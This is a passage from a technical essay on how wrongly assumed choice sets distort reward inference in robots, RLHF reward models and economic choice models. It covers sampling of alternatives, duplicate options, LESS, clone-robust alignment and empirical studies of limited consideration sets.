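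The group has since extended the approach. In *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans*, Losey (2025) describes treating demonstrations, corrections and preferences all as comparisons between what a person did and what they could have done instead. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) uses alternatives to learn how to act without first inferring a reward. Its alternatives are actions that an imperfect teacher might have intended but didn't show, whereas the earlier algorithm used simpler actions that the teacher had, in effect, improved on.

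### Which error makes a robot overconfident?

The two groups' results conflict on how the assumed options affect the robot's confidence. In the gridworld trials, assuming too few options (A1) made the robot overconfident, and assuming too many (A2) made it underconfident. Proposition 1 suggests the opposite, as do Jonnavittula and Losey's simulations.

If people never err and the prior is uniform, the gridworld pattern can't occur. The robot gives equal probability to every candidate reward function it hasn't ruled out, so the entropy is the logarithm of the number remaining. Extra options can only rule out more candidates, so they can't raise the entropy. With an uneven prior, ruling out a candidate can raise it. If three candidates start at 90%, 5% and 5%, ruling out the first leaves the other two at 50% each and raises the entropy from 0.57 to 1 bit. But the gridworld robot started with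 a uniform prior, so an uneven prior doesn't explain its results.

The effect of extra options might depend on whether the robot expects mistakes. The simulated person in the gridworlds never made mistakes, but the robot's model allowed for them. If a robot assumes perfect choices, an extra option affects its inference only if some candidate reward function ranks that option above the chosen one. If it assumes noisy choices, an extra option that is nearly as good can also count against the candidates that explained the choice best.

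Suppose the person can take path v or path u, and takes v. The robot wrongly assumes that they could also have taken x, which crosses as much lava as v but takes 2.3 time steps instead of 2. This is an A2 error. The table shows how the robot's entropy depends on the beta it assumes.

| Beta | Entropy with the correct set, {v, u} | Entropy with {v, u, x} | Effect of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.53 bits | 1.68 bits | Underconfident |
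| 10 | 1.00 bits | 0.28 bits | Overconfident |
| Infinity | 1.00 bits | 0 bits | Overconfident |

At a beta of 1, anyone who dislikes lava would often take x, whatever they think of delay. Because the person didn't take it, the robot's belief that they dislike lava falls from 88% to 82%. At a beta of 10, someone who dislikes lava would usually take x only if they also like delay. The robot therefore becomes 95% sure that the person dislikes both lava and delay, compared with 50% under the correct set. Swapping the true and assumed sets gives an A1 error with the opposite effect at each value of beta.

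So a low beta could produce the gridworld results, but we can't tell whether it did without knowing the value Freedman and colleagues used. Jonnavittula and Losey's simulations covered a range of values, and the robot that assumed too many options was still overconfident. The choice sets also differed. The gridworld sets were drawn at random from paths that each suit some candidate reward, whereas Jonnavittula and Losey's robot assumed that everything was possible. Both published versions of Freedman and colleagues' paper define entropy change in the same way and give the same figures, so a misprint in one version isn't the cause. Rerunning the gridworld trials at several values of beta would show whether noise is the explanation.

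The robot's confidence depends on how much better some candidate rewards explain the person's choice than others, not on how likely the choice was overall. *Introduction to Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, an online explainer, offers the simpler intuition that a robot with a small set becomes more confident because it sees the person pick the best option and knows of few others. This can't be right in general. If the set holds only one option, the robot expects the person to pick it whatever they want, so it learns nothing from the choice.

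### Better options are more dangerous than extra ones

Much of the disagreement about set size disappears if we ask which options are wrong instead of how many. A choice moves the robot's estimate towards the truth when the chosen option's true reward is above the average for C_R, the robot's assumed choice set. Adding bad options to the set lowers that average, and so does replacing good options with clumsy variants of the demonstration. The harmful options are those better than anything the person could manage.

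If the person has limited abilities, a large set that covers everything feasible will include options they lacked. A small set can avoid these options, but only if the designer guesses well. Suppose each option the designer adds has a 90% chance of having been available to the person, independently of the others. The chance that all of them were available is 59% with five added options and 12% with 20. So a guessed small set will often include some options the person lacked and omit others they had. It is then not a subset of the person's true options, and the error falls in class A3 or B3.

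The assumed choice set is in class B3 if it wrongly includes an option better than everything the person could do. Jonnavittula and Losey reduce this risk by adding mostly simpler versions of what the person did. Including a clumsy variant that the person couldn't have produced usually does little harm, since they would have rejected it anyway. A designer who instead fills a small set with a few sensible-looking routes takes a much bigger risk.

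### A break-even calculation

We can use the average regrets from the gridworld trials to make a rough comparison. Suppose that a fraction q of a designer's oversized sets are B2 errors and the rest are A2 errors. Their average regret is then

−0.04 × (1 − q) + 0.228 × q

A true subset that includes the best option is an A1 error, with an average regret of 0.04. The oversized set does better than the subset if the person could demonstrate the best option in more than about 70% of cases (1 − 0.08 / 0.268). Below that threshold, the subset does better.

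The data are far too weak to support this threshold. Because the A1 and A2 results mirror each other, an error in one average shifts the other in the opposite direction. If the true A1 average were zero, which is less than half a standard error below the estimate, the subset would do better whenever there were any B2 errors. If the true average were one standard error above the estimate, the threshold would be 76%.

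The calculation also assumes that the small set is a true subset. If more than about 9% of the designer's small sets are instead B3 errors, with an average regret of 2.059, and the rest are A1 errors, the small sets do worse on average than oversized sets that are always in class B2. This figure is no more reliable than the first, since a few extreme trials dominate the B3 average, but it shows that rare, severe errors could cancel the benefit of a small set.

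### Estimating preferences from a sample of options

Economists have described more precisely when a small set is safe. McFadden's *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* applies the 1978 sampling method to people choosing where to live, because a city has too many homes to list.

The method relies on a property of the Boltzmann rule called independence from irrelevant alternatives. It means that the odds between two options depend only on those two:

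P(c | theta, C) / P(d | theta, C) = exp(beta × [r_theta(c) − r_theta(d)])

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the rest of C. If someone is three times as likely to pick one house as another, that ratio stays the same when other houses come on or off the market. A researcher can therefore learn from the comparison between a few houses without knowing about the others.

The researcher also has to account for how they picked the sample. Let π(D | c) be the probability of ending up with the sample D if the person chose c. Using a derivation by Bayes' rule, Dekker and Bansal (2021), in *A Bayesian perspective on sampling of alternatives*, show that the probability of the choice, given the sample, is

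P(c | theta, D) = π(D | c) × exp(beta × r_theta(c)) / [sum over every c′ in D of π(D | c′) × exp(beta × r_theta(c′))]

The denominator for the full set doesn't appear, because it is the same for every option in D and cancels.

McFadden's first condition, which he calls positive conditioning, is that each option in D could have led to D if the person had chosen it. If this holds, the researcher knows π, and people choose by the Boltzmann rule, then the preferences inferred with the formula converge to the right ones as the number of observed choices grows. Under the stronger condition described earlier, which McFadden calls uniform conditioning, each option was equally likely to lead to D, so the π terms cancel and the ordinary Boltzmann formula is enough.

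*Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (Guevara, 2026) gives an example of a scheme that meets the stronger condition. The researcher starts with ten options, keeps the chosen one, and picks two of the other nine at random. There are 36 possible pairs, so π is 1/36 whichever option the person chose.

When uniform conditioning fails, the inferred preferences can be wrong even if every route in every sample was available. For example, a driver might have a choice of two motorways and 20 back roads, and like all 22 routes equally. After each trip, a researcher compares the driver's route with one random route of the other type. The driver takes a back road on 91% of trips because there are more of them, so the ordinary formula makes it look as if the driver strongly prefers back roads.

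The correction fixes this. If the driver took a back road, the chance of drawing a particular motorway is 1/2. If the driver took a motorway, the chance of drawing a particular back road is only 1/20. When the sample contains one of each, the corrected formula therefore predicts that a driver with no preference is ten times as likely to have taken the back road as the motorway.

These guarantees need a lot of data, but a robot may have only a few demonstrations. Dekker and Bansal therefore study the whole Bayesian belief instead of only the best estimate. They prove that uniform conditioning is enough to minimise the expected loss of information from sampling, and that other schemes may lose more. Very small samples are also a poor idea because they contain few trade-offs to learn from. The paper cites advice to sample at least an eighth of the options, and preferably a quarter.

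Jonnavittula and Losey's algorithm doesn't meet McFadden's conditions. Simplifying a complicated path can produce a simple one, but not the reverse. If the person had demonstrated the simple path, the robot would have built a different set, so positive conditioning fails. The algorithm may still work, but its support has to come from experiments and the assumption that people's effort reveals what they want, not from McFadden's theorem.

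### Using past choices as the set

Transport researchers sometimes build the choice set from a person's past choices, despite the warning in Proposition 4. Guevara proves that the ordinary Boltzmann formula can then give the right preferences as the numbers of people and past choices grow. Guevara assumes that the options, their features and people's preferences stay the same from one choice to the next, and that only the random part of the choice varies.

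Guevara also simulated 1,000 people who each considered only ten of 100 options, and tested whether models could recover the ratio between two weights in their reward function. A model that assumed everyone had considered all 100 options overestimated this ratio by 32%. Models that used past choices did much better, especially when the features of the options stayed the same.

| Past choices per person | Error if features stay the same | Error if features change each time |
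|---|---|---|
| 5 | +4.6% | −13% |
| 10 | +1.8% | −8.8% |
| 20 | +0.8% | −4.8% |
| 40 | +0.8% | −1.0% |

None of the errors in the middle column was statistically distinguishable from zero. The method worked even though people revealed little of their choice sets. With features fixed, 16% of people picked the same option all six times (five past choices and the one under study), and almost nobody revealed more than five of their ten options. Waiting for one person to reveal every option takes too long, as Jonnavittula and Losey say, but a researcher who can combine records from 1,000 people with the same preferences doesn't need any of them to do so.

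The method recovers how people trade one feature against another much better than how strongly they feel about either. With five past choices and fixed features, it estimated a true weight of 0.5 as 0.185 on average. With one past choice, it would learn nothing. Under the proof's assumptions, someone who picks two different options on two occasions is equally likely to pick them in either order, so the order doesn't show which they like more. A robot using short histories would therefore tend to underestimate how strongly people feel.

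The right-hand column is probably closer to a robot's situation, because furniture moves and tasks change between demonstrations. In that column, it took 40 past choices for most of the error to disappear, and by then 75% of people had picked each of their ten options at least once.

### When options are too similar or people too different

McFadden's result assumes independence from irrelevant alternatives, which McFadden warns is often implausible for housing. Two similar homes in the same neighbourhood share features that the researcher can't see, such as a pleasant street. If one comes off the market, most of the people who wanted it will probably switch to the other, whereas the assumption implies that they would spread across all the remaining homes in proportion to each home's existing odds of being chosen. Guevara and Ben-Akiva point out that the assumption is most likely to fail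 in large choice sets, which is also where sampling is most useful. Researchers have extended McFadden's method to models that allow for similarity, but these usually need further corrections.

Differences in people's tastes cause another problem. In *The Choice Set Matters*, Campbell (2026) studies a researcher who leaves luxury cars out of the choice set. This doesn't change the estimated weights if everyone has the same tastes apart from random noise, the model includes a separate constant for each market, and the model is otherwise correct. If tastes differ, the estimates can change, because the missing cars are the most informative about buyers who care a lot about quality and little about price. A robot that learns one reward function from many users could make a similar mistake, even if every option it considers was available to all of them.

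For a robot learning from a single person, similarity between options is the more serious problem. Most paths across a room have countless near-copies that differ by a few centimetres, and the Boltzmann rule counts each one as a separate option.

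## The same options counted, grouped or described differently

A learner can list exactly the options a person had and still mispredict their choices by counting near-duplicates as separate options. Suppose two equally good paths lead to a goal, one on the left and one on the right. Under the Boltzmann rule, people take the left path 50% of the time. If two more paths almost identical to the right one are added, the left path's share drops to 25% because the rule treats all four as separate options, although most people would still see a choice between left and right. None of the five classes covers this error, because C_R and C_H contain the same options.

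The economist Gérard Debreu raised the problem in 1960, in a review of the book in which R. Duncan Luce set out his choice axiom. Blavatskyy (2024), in *Debreu's choice model*, notes that Debreu's own example was a choice between a Debussy quartet and a Beethoven symphony, to which he added the same symphony with a different conductor. Economists now usually use an example with buses. Someone is equally likely to travel by car or by blue bus, and then the bus company adds a red bus that is otherwise identical. The two buses should split the bus trips and leave the car at 50%, but under Luce's axiom the car's share falls to 33%.

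### How duplicates distort the inferred reward

If the assumed set contains n copies of an option with reward r, they contribute n × exp(beta × r) to the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. This can be rewritten as

n × exp(beta × r) = exp(beta × [r + ln(n) / beta])

So listing an option n times has the same effect as listing it once and adding a bonus of ln(n) / beta to its reward. With three copies and a beta of 1, the bonus is 1.10. The bonus shrinks as beta grows and disappears for a person who never errs, because repeating a constraint doesn't rule out any more rewards.

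The bonus makes the learner expect most people to take the right-hand paths, so it learns little when someone goes right and too much when someone goes left. Suppose a person values their preferred side at 2 and the other side at 1, the learner starts at 50% for each preference, and beta is 1.

| Right-hand paths the learner counts | Belief in "prefers right" after the person goes right | Belief in "prefers left" after the person goes left |
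|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 3 | 63% | 81% |
| 100 | 51% | 88% |

These errors accumulate over repeated choices. Someone who prefers the right and treats all the right-hand paths as one option will go right on about seven trips in ten. After ten trips, seven of them to the right, a learner that counts 100 right-hand paths separately assigns a 99.7% probability to this person preferring the left.

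### Weighting each option by how unusual it is

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, point out that a robot's possible paths are crowded together in some regions, while a path that squeezes between two obstacles has few neighbours. Their alternative to the Boltzmann rule, called LESS (Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections), divides each option's weight by the density of options like it:

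P(c | theta, C) is proportional to exp(beta × r_theta(c)) / [sum over every c′ in C of s(c, c′)]

Here s(c, c′) measures how similar two options are. Bobu and colleagues use a bell curve, exp(−d² / 2σ²), where d is the distance between the two options' features. The bandwidth σ sets how close the options must be to count as similar. Every option is fully similar to itself, so an option with no neighbours has a density of 1. In the example, each right-hand path has a density of about 3, so the three together get the same weight as the left path, and the left path's share returns to 50%.

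The model adapts the attribute rule from economics, in which people first choose an attribute they want and then choose among the options that have it. Bobu and colleagues treat a path's full list of features as its attribute. Paths with identical features then share a single option's probability, and the bell curve extends this sharing to paths with similar features.

The probabilities LESS assigns depend heavily on the bandwidth, σ. If the left path is at 0 on a line and the right-hand paths are at 9, 10 and 11, a σ of 3 gives the left path a probability of 48%. With a σ of 0.1, no two paths count as similar, and with a σ of 100, they all do. In both cases, every path has about the same density, so the left path's probability returns to 25%.

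Bobu and colleagues set σ automatically by finding the value that best fits the density of a sample of paths. But their printed formula has no best value, because it counts each path as its own neighbour, so the fit keeps improving as σ shrinks towards zero. In that limit, LESS becomes the Boltzmann rule again unless some paths have identical features. The usual remedy is to leave each path out of its own sum.

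### Do people choose this way?

Bobu and colleagues tested LESS against the Boltzmann rule by asking 80 people online to choose a short path across a grid while avoiding an obstacle. A control group saw one good path on each side of the obstacle, plus a bad path as an attention check. The other group saw the same paths and two more good ones on the right.

In the control group, 47.5% of people went left. This figure reflects any existing preference for one side, so it can be used to calculate each model's prediction for the second group. The Boltzmann rule predicted that 23% would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5%. The actual share was 41%, which differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction (p < 0.05) but not from the LESS prediction (p = 0.4).

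The result favours LESS, but the p-value overstates the evidence. The second group had only 37 people after exclusions, and the test treats the control group's 47.5% as exact, although it comes from about 40 people. If we allow for chance in both groups, the result is about 1.8 standard errors from the Boltzmann prediction, for a p-value of about 0.08. People also favoured one of the three right-hand paths over the other two, which neither model predicted. Bobu and colleagues suggest that people may have cared about something the models left out, such as distance from the obstacle.

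### What changes when the robot uses LESS

Bobu and colleagues next simulated people teaching a robot whether to stay close to two objects or keep away from them. Half the simulated people chose paths by the Boltzmann rule and half by LESS, with 1,200 sets of demonstrations for each. The robot inferred the reward more accurately when its model matched the simulated person's, whichever model that was. The simulations therefore show that the choice of model matters, but the evidence for LESS still comes from the online study.

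In some of these simulations, the Boltzmann learner reached the right conclusion for a poor reason. One set of demonstrations contained two paths from a crowded region that passed near the second object, and others from a sparse region that avoided both objects. The LESS learner gave weight to both groups and split its belief between two rewards. The Boltzmann learner gave almost no weight to the crowded paths and became confident, correctly, that the person wanted to avoid both objects. If the misleading paths had come from the sparse region instead, it would have been just as confident in the wrong answer.

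LESS depends on the robot measuring similarity roughly as people do. In another simulation, LESS still did better than the Boltzmann rule when people grouped paths partly by their average position on the grid, which the robot didn't take into account. Bobu and colleagues advise caution about this result, because if a feature unknown to the robot makes every option look different to the person, even someone who follows LESS will behave almost as the Boltzmann rule predicts.

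### Sampling paths for a robot arm

For a real arm, designers usually compute the denominator from a sample of paths. Bobu and colleagues tested how much the sample matters when the robot has only one demonstration. They asked 12 people to guide a seven-jointed arm by hand while it carried a coffee mug. Depending on the task, people had to keep the mug close to the table, away from a laptop or away from their own body. For each demonstration, the robot inferred the reward ten times at each sample size (10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 paths), using a different random sample each time.

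The same demonstration could lead to different beliefs depending on which paths were sampled. In one example from the table task, two samples of 100 paths led to the same most likely reward, but the Boltzmann learner was much more confident with one than the other. LESS gave more consistent beliefs. In the laptop task, its advantage was clear with samples of up to 100 paths and had disappeared by 300. The table task showed a similar pattern, but in the task about the person's own body the two methods differed significantly only at 1,000 paths.

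When Bobu and colleagues pooled all 12 people's demonstrations of a task, the result reversed and the Boltzmann learner was more consistent. They think this is because, among 12 demonstrations, at least one is likely to fall in a sparse region whichever sample the robot uses. The Boltzmann learner gives that demonstration so much weight that it reaches much the same conclusion every time.

Nobody knew the true reward in these tasks, though, so consistency doesn't show that a learner was accurate. A learner that always follows the most unusual of 12 people is consistent, but it may misjudge the other 11. Bobu and colleagues leave open whether the Boltzmann rule is better when demonstrations are plentiful and varied.

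### The same options on a different scale

Drawing more samples reduces random sampling error, but the designer still has to decide which quantity to sample evenly. Suppose a driver covers 10 km at 30 km/h, which takes 20 minutes, and could have driven at any speed from 10 to 100 km/h. A learner with no prior leaning has to infer whether the driver likes long trips.

If the learner spreads its options evenly by speed, the average trip takes 15 minutes. The driver's trip took longer, so the learner infers that the driver likes long trips. If it spreads the same options evenly by duration, from 6 to 60 minutes, the average is 33 minutes. The driver's trip was shorter than that, so the learner infers that the driver likes short trips. Both lists contain all the possible trips and no impossible ones.

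LESS would remove the conflict by evening out the options along whichever feature it uses to measure similarity, but the designer still has to choose that feature. If it is duration, the learner infers that the driver likes short trips, and if it is speed, the learner infers the opposite. The right choice depends on which trips feel alike to the driver.

### Repeated answers in chatbot training

Chatbot developers face the same problem when they ask people to choose among several replies, some of which say nearly the same thing. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, tested this with answers to whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. The researchers simulated the human judges with GPT-4, asking for its favourite concise answer 30% of the time and its favourite informative one 70%.

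When each question came with one GPT-3.5 answer and one GPT-4 answer, the learned reward function correctly scored the GPT-4 answers higher and picked the preferred answer in about 70% of new pairs. The researchers then trained it on sets of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. The judges still chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, but the reward function now tended to score GPT-3.5 answers higher, and its accuracy fell below 50%.

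If three similar answers share 70% of the choices equally, each gets about 23%, less than the 30% for the lone GPT-3.5 answer. The Boltzmann rule can fit these shares only by giving the lone answer the highest reward. The learner in this experiment had the exact list of four answers, so even an explicit choice set doesn't prevent the error that duplicates cause.

Comparing answers two at a time avoids this failure, but duplicates can still cause trouble when people disagree. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that the standard method then ranks answers by their average win rate against all the answers in the data, so the ranking depends on which opponents appear most often. Suppose people choose between descriptions of Paris that focus on art, romance or food. Art beats romance 40% of the time and food 85% of the time, while romance beats food 70% of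 the time.

| Descriptions in the data | Average win rate for art | Average win rate for romance |
|---|---|---|
| Art, romance, food | 62.5% | 65% |
| Art, romance, food, a near-copy of food | 70% | 66.7% |

Adding a second description of the food moves art ahead of romance, although nobody's tastes have changed. Procaccia and colleagues saw a similar switch in a simulation with descriptions of Paris written by a language model. Romance had the highest average reward in the original data, and art overtook it when the researchers added near-copies.

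Their remedy resembles LESS. They weight each answer by the share of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other answer in the data, so near-copies split a weight between them. They prove that adding a close enough copy of an answer then changes the learned rewards only slightly, and in the Paris simulation the rewards barely changed. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) proposes this kind of robustness as a natural first benchmark for learning rewards from comparisons. It is less clear how much the remedy would help in practice, because Procaccia and colleagues built their data to show the problem and didn't measure how common near-copies are in real training data.

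### One path or many small steps

Breaking a demonstration into steps, as Larian and colleagues do, also groups the options. Their formula for each step is

P(action a in state s) = exp(beta × Q(s, a)) / [sum over every action b available in s of exp(beta × Q(s, b))]

Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect if they take action a now and act as well as possible afterwards. The probability of a whole demonstration is the product of these terms.

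In the example with one path on the left and three on the right, suppose the right-hand paths split only after the first step. The person first chooses between two actions of equal value, so the left path gets 50% and the three right-hand paths share the other 50%, at 17% each. LESS gives the same figures, but here the learner doesn't need a measure of similarity.

However, the grouping depends on where the paths divide. If all four split at the starting point, the first step has four actions and the left path gets 25% again. Two paths that split early count as very different even if they then run side by side, and two that share a long first stretch count as similar until they split, even if they end in different rooms.

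The result also depends on how the learner values a step. Q counts only the best continuation, so a turning that leads to three good paths is worth no more than a turning that leads to one. Some versions of inverse reinforcement learning instead sum the exponentiated rewards of all the continuations. The right turning then gets three times the weight of the left, and the left path has a probability of 25% even though the learner models the choice step by step.

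### A push and an instruction

A robot can draw very different conclusions from a push on its arm depending on whether it reads the push as a correction or as an improvement. Suppose the arm would pass 10 cm from a vase, and someone pushes it 5 cm further away. They may want the arm as far from the vase as possible, so that each extra 5 cm adds 1 to the reward. Or they may want it exactly 15 cm away, so that each 5 cm of error reduces the reward by 1. The robot initially gives each possibility a 50% probability and uses a beta of 1.

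If the robot reads the push as a correction, it assumes the person could have pushed 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 cm. Someone who wanted the greatest distance would probably have pushed harder, so the robot becomes 94% sure that the person wants exactly 15 cm. If it reads the push as an improvement, it compares only the old path with the new one. Both kinds of person would prefer the new path equally strongly, so the robot stays 50% sure.

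Jeon and colleagues call the first reading a "correction", while Larian and colleagues use the term for the second. Two robots that learn from corrections may therefore infer different rewards from the same push. The two-option reading is safer after a careless nudge but wastes information when the person places the arm carefully.

The meaning of a spoken instruction depends on what else the speaker could have said. Jeon and colleagues point out that a robot can obey "Do not go into the water" by not moving at all, but someone who wanted that would probably have told the robot to stay put. Linguists call this pragmatic reasoning, and a robot does it automatically if it models the instruction as a choice from a set of sentences.

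To see how much the set matters, suppose the robot can stay put, cross a bridge to a goal or swim there. The speaker wants it either to cross the bridge or to stay put, and values whichever one they want at 2 and the other two outcomes at 0. The robot scores each sentence by the average reward of the behaviours that fit it, and assumes a beta of 2.

| Sentences the robot thinks the speaker considered | Belief that the speaker wants it to cross the bridge |
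|---|---|
| "Do not go into the water", "Go to the goal", "Stay where you are" | 80% |
| "Do not go into the water", "Go to the goal" | 36% |

If the speaker never thought of saying "Stay where you are", the 80% has no basis. A robot that knows many possible commands risks making this error with anyone who knows only a few of them.

Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people's praise and criticism of a robot depended on how well it did compared with what they had expected. A thumbs-down therefore means that the robot's behaviour was worse than the behaviour the person had in mind, which the robot may never have seen.

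### Choosing which kind of feedback to give

A person who can push a robot, talk to it or switch it off also chooses which of these to do. Jeon and colleagues call this the meta-choice and model it with a second Boltzmann rule:

P(feedback type i) is proportional to exp(beta_0 × expected reward from using type i)

The parameter beta_0 sets how reliably the person picks the best type. They then pick a particular push or sentence by the ordinary rule.

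In one of the paper's simulations, a robot is heading towards a goal near some lava, and the person can either correct its path or switch it off. In the first layout, every available correction leads through lava, so switching the robot off is best. A robot that takes into account the person's choice of feedback type (the meta-choice) becomes more confident that lava is bad, because the person preferred no progress to any of the corrections. In the second layout, a correction is best, and the person's choice not to switch the robot off is evidence that they care about reaching the goal. In both layouts, this robot learns more than a robot that considers only the options within the type of feedback it received.

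This extra evidence exists only if the person weighed the types. Someone may press the off switch because it is the only control they know, or because a heavy arm is hard to push. Jeon and colleagues tested what happens when the robot is wrong about this, using simulated people with different true values of beta_0 and robots that assumed values from 0 to 10. When the true value was 0, so that the person picked a type at random, a robot that assumed they had weighed the types formed a belief far from the correct one and had high regret, measured against the best behaviour under the true reward. When the true value was 2.5 or more, assuming the wrong value had very little effect on the robot's belief.

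The simulated person with a beta_0 of 0 also represents someone who thinks of only one type of feedback. In either case, the reward they have in mind doesn't affect which type they use, so the robot should learn nothing about the reward from the type. Jeon and colleagues conclude that it is safer to ignore the meta-choice when a person seems bad at choosing between types. The robot then loses some evidence, but it doesn't treat the reward the person wants as less likely just because they didn't make corrections they never thought of.

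## How large the errors are in data on real human choices

Most of the errors described so far come from studies of simulated people, whose choice sets the researchers specified. Economists and psychologists have also found ways to estimate how many options real people consider, and how large a model's errors are if it assumes they consider every option.

### People weigh only a few options

Chevalier (2014), in *Discussion of Honka, Hortacsu, and Vitorino*, comments on a study of how people in the United States choose a bank. On average, people knew of 6.7 of the 18 banks in the data and considered 2.2 before choosing one. Chevalier notes that putting all 18 banks in the choice set would make people look less responsive to interest rates, since every bank with a better rate would count as one they had turned down.

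*Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, by Morris, Phillips and colleagues, describes nine experiments in which 3,972 people had to think of the options themselves. They typically reported considering two to four. In one experiment, people imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner, then listed and rated every dish that had come to mind.

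People rated 66% of the dishes that came to mind as above average for how much they generally liked them, but only 49% as above average for that evening. They rated 85% of the dishes they chose as above average for that evening. So general liking mostly determined which dishes people thought of, and the dental restrictions determined which of those they picked. These figures rely on people remembering what they had considered a moment earlier.

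In another experiment, researchers controlled 324 people's preferences by teaching them that each month of the year was worth between 1 and 12 points. They then asked people to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet, and told them that the points no longer mattered. Even so, the odds of a month coming to mind were about 1.4 times as high for a month that had been worth 12 points as for one that had been worth 1. The old points had no detectable effect on which of the months that came to mind people chose.

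Considering only a few options can be sensible. Morris and colleagues simulated an agent with limited time and 1,000 possible actions. Evaluating an action took one unit of time, and performing it took 25. When an action's usual value was an imperfect guide to its current value, the agent did best by considering between 2 and 12 actions.

This suggests that missing options are not a random sample. On an ordinary evening, the best dinner is probably one of the dishes that come to mind, so a learner that assumes a longer list makes a class A error. In a situation that is unusual for most people, such as showing a robot how to do a task, the best option may be something they rarely have reason to think of, and the same assumption then leads to a class B error.

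### The same choice with and without a menu

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval-constrained valuation*, tested whether the choice set explains what people choose. They asked 2,811 people for their favourite in one of six categories, such as fast food chains, fruit or running shoes. Some picked from a menu, and others had to think of an answer themselves. A separate group of 256 people listed as many items in a category as they could, which showed how easily each item comes to mind.

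People chose McDonald's, apples and salmon more often without a menu than with one. In general, the items chosen more often without a menu were the ones people recalled most easily. A learner that used the answers given without a menu and assumed everyone had considered every restaurant would therefore overestimate how much people like McDonald's.

The researchers then tried to predict the answers without a menu using only data from the other two groups. Their formula averages over the lists that might come to mind:

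P(choose i) is proportional to the sum over every list m of P(m comes to mind) × P(choose i from m)

The last term is the Boltzmann rule, with rewards estimated from the people who had a menu. Zhang and colleagues compared this formula with the Boltzmann rule applied to the full list and a model that uses recall but treats all recalled items as equally good.

| Model | Variation in popularity explained, average of six categories | Fast food only |
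|---|---|---|
| Every option considered | 69% | 45% |
| Recall only | 53% | 81% |
| Boltzmann choice from what comes to mind | 94% | 96% |

This is unusually good evidence because the first and last models use the same rewards and differ only in the choice set, and the researchers didn't fit either model to the answers it was predicting. The predictions are for groups, though, so we can't tell from them which restaurants any one person had forgotten.

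Recall alone doesn't make an option popular. People recalled Adidas nearly as often as Nike, but only Nike was chosen much more often when there was no menu. People who thought of Adidas had usually thought of Nike too, and preferred it.

### Overlooked computers look like bad computers

In markets with many new products, buyers can't know them all. Goeree (2008), in *Limited Information and Advertising in the US Personal Computer Industry*, studied sales of 723 computer models to American households between 1996 and 1998, when the 15 leading firms introduced about 200 new products a year. Goeree estimated each household's chance of knowing about each computer from how much the firm advertised it, how long it had been on sale, and what similar people read and watch. By these estimates, households earning under $60,000 would know of roughly 41% of the computers without seeing an advert.

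Goeree compared this limited-information model with a standard one that assumes every buyer knows about every computer. The standard model greatly overestimated how sensitive buyers are to price. It estimated that a 1% price rise on one line of Compaq Presario computers would cut sales by 29%, compared with 3.5% in the limited-information model. It also put the typical markup, the share of the price left after production costs, at 5% instead of 15%.

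Suppose three firms sell identical computers and each buyer knows about only one of them. If a model assumes that buyers know about all three, they appear to choose at random among identical products, so the model predicts that a firm that raises its price will lose most of its customers to the other two. In fact, those customers can't switch because they don't know the other firms exist. In the bank study, using the full list had the opposite effect and made people look less sensitive to interest rates. A choice set that is too large can therefore bias the estimate in either direction.

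Reviewers praised Apple's PowerBook G3, and it had a reputation as the fastest notebook in the world, but it had been on sale for only five months and sold little. The standard model made the same mistake as the supermarket robot, attributing the low sales to low quality on features missing from the data. The limited-information model estimated that the notebook's quality was significantly higher and that few buyers knew about it.

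However, nobody observed what these buyers knew, so the gap between 5% and 15% is a difference between two models' estimates and doesn't measure the error in either. Adverts might also work by making people like a product more. Goeree tested a model that assumes this, and used each model to predict the market shares of six leading firms from observable features alone. On the published figures, the limited-information model came within 10% of the actual share for four firms, the liking model for three and the standard model for none. The standard model clearly failed this test, while the other two did almost equally well.

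### When people screen options with a rule

People also shorten a long list by ruling out options that fail some test, such as costing too much. Li, Adamowicz and Swait (2015), in *The effect of choice set misspecification on welfare measures*, simulated people who do this, so the right answers were known. In environmental policy, economists use people's choices to estimate how much an improvement is worth to them in money. Typical models that ignored the screening or got it wrong underestimated this value by 30–50%. Models that approximated the screening could sometimes avoid the bias.

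A made-up example shows how an error of this size can arise. Visitors choose between a free, polluted lake and a clean one that charges a fee. Each visitor values clean water at $40 and chooses by the Boltzmann rule, with each dollar worth 0.1 units of reward and a beta of 1. At a $10 fee, 95% go to the clean lake, and at a $30 fee, 73% do.

Now suppose that half the visitors never look at lakes charging more than $20, although they would enjoy the clean lake as much as anyone. At a fee of $30, only 37% of all visitors go to the clean lake. A model in which everyone considers both lakes can fit this share only with a higher sensitivity to price, and it gives an estimate of $27 for the value of clean water.

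| Screening rule used by half the visitors | Clean lake's share at $10 | Clean lake's share at $30 | Estimated value of clean water |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 73% | $40 |
| Ignore lakes charging over $20 | 95% | 37% | $27 |
| Ignore polluted lakes | 98% | 87% | $50 |

As the last row shows, the error can also go the other way. If people rule out polluted options instead of those with high fees, the model overestimates the value of clean water. The underestimates that Li and colleagues found are therefore better evidence of how large the error can be than of which direction it will take.

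### "None of these" can hide other options

Researchers who use surveys can make the opposite mistake and assume too few options. Economists often describe hypothetical products and ask people to choose one or none. Someone asked about improved facilities at a tourist site might answer "none" because they would rather keep the money, or because they already know a better place to go. If the researcher assumes the first reason, the assumed choice set leaves out the real places people could go instead.

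The earlier result that a learner can safely leave options out doesn't help here, because choices of the missing options stay in the data under the label "none". If keeping the money has a reward of zero, the weight of "none" in the Boltzmann formula is really

1 + sum over every hidden alternative d of exp(beta × r(d))

With a beta of 1 and one hidden alternative worth 2, "none" appears to be worth ln(1 + exp(2)), or 2.13, instead of 0. If everyone has the same hidden alternatives and likes them equally, a separate constant for "none" can account for this error, and the learner will still get the trade-offs between the listed products right. But if people with better alternatives nearby also differ in income or tastes, the other weights can be wrong too.

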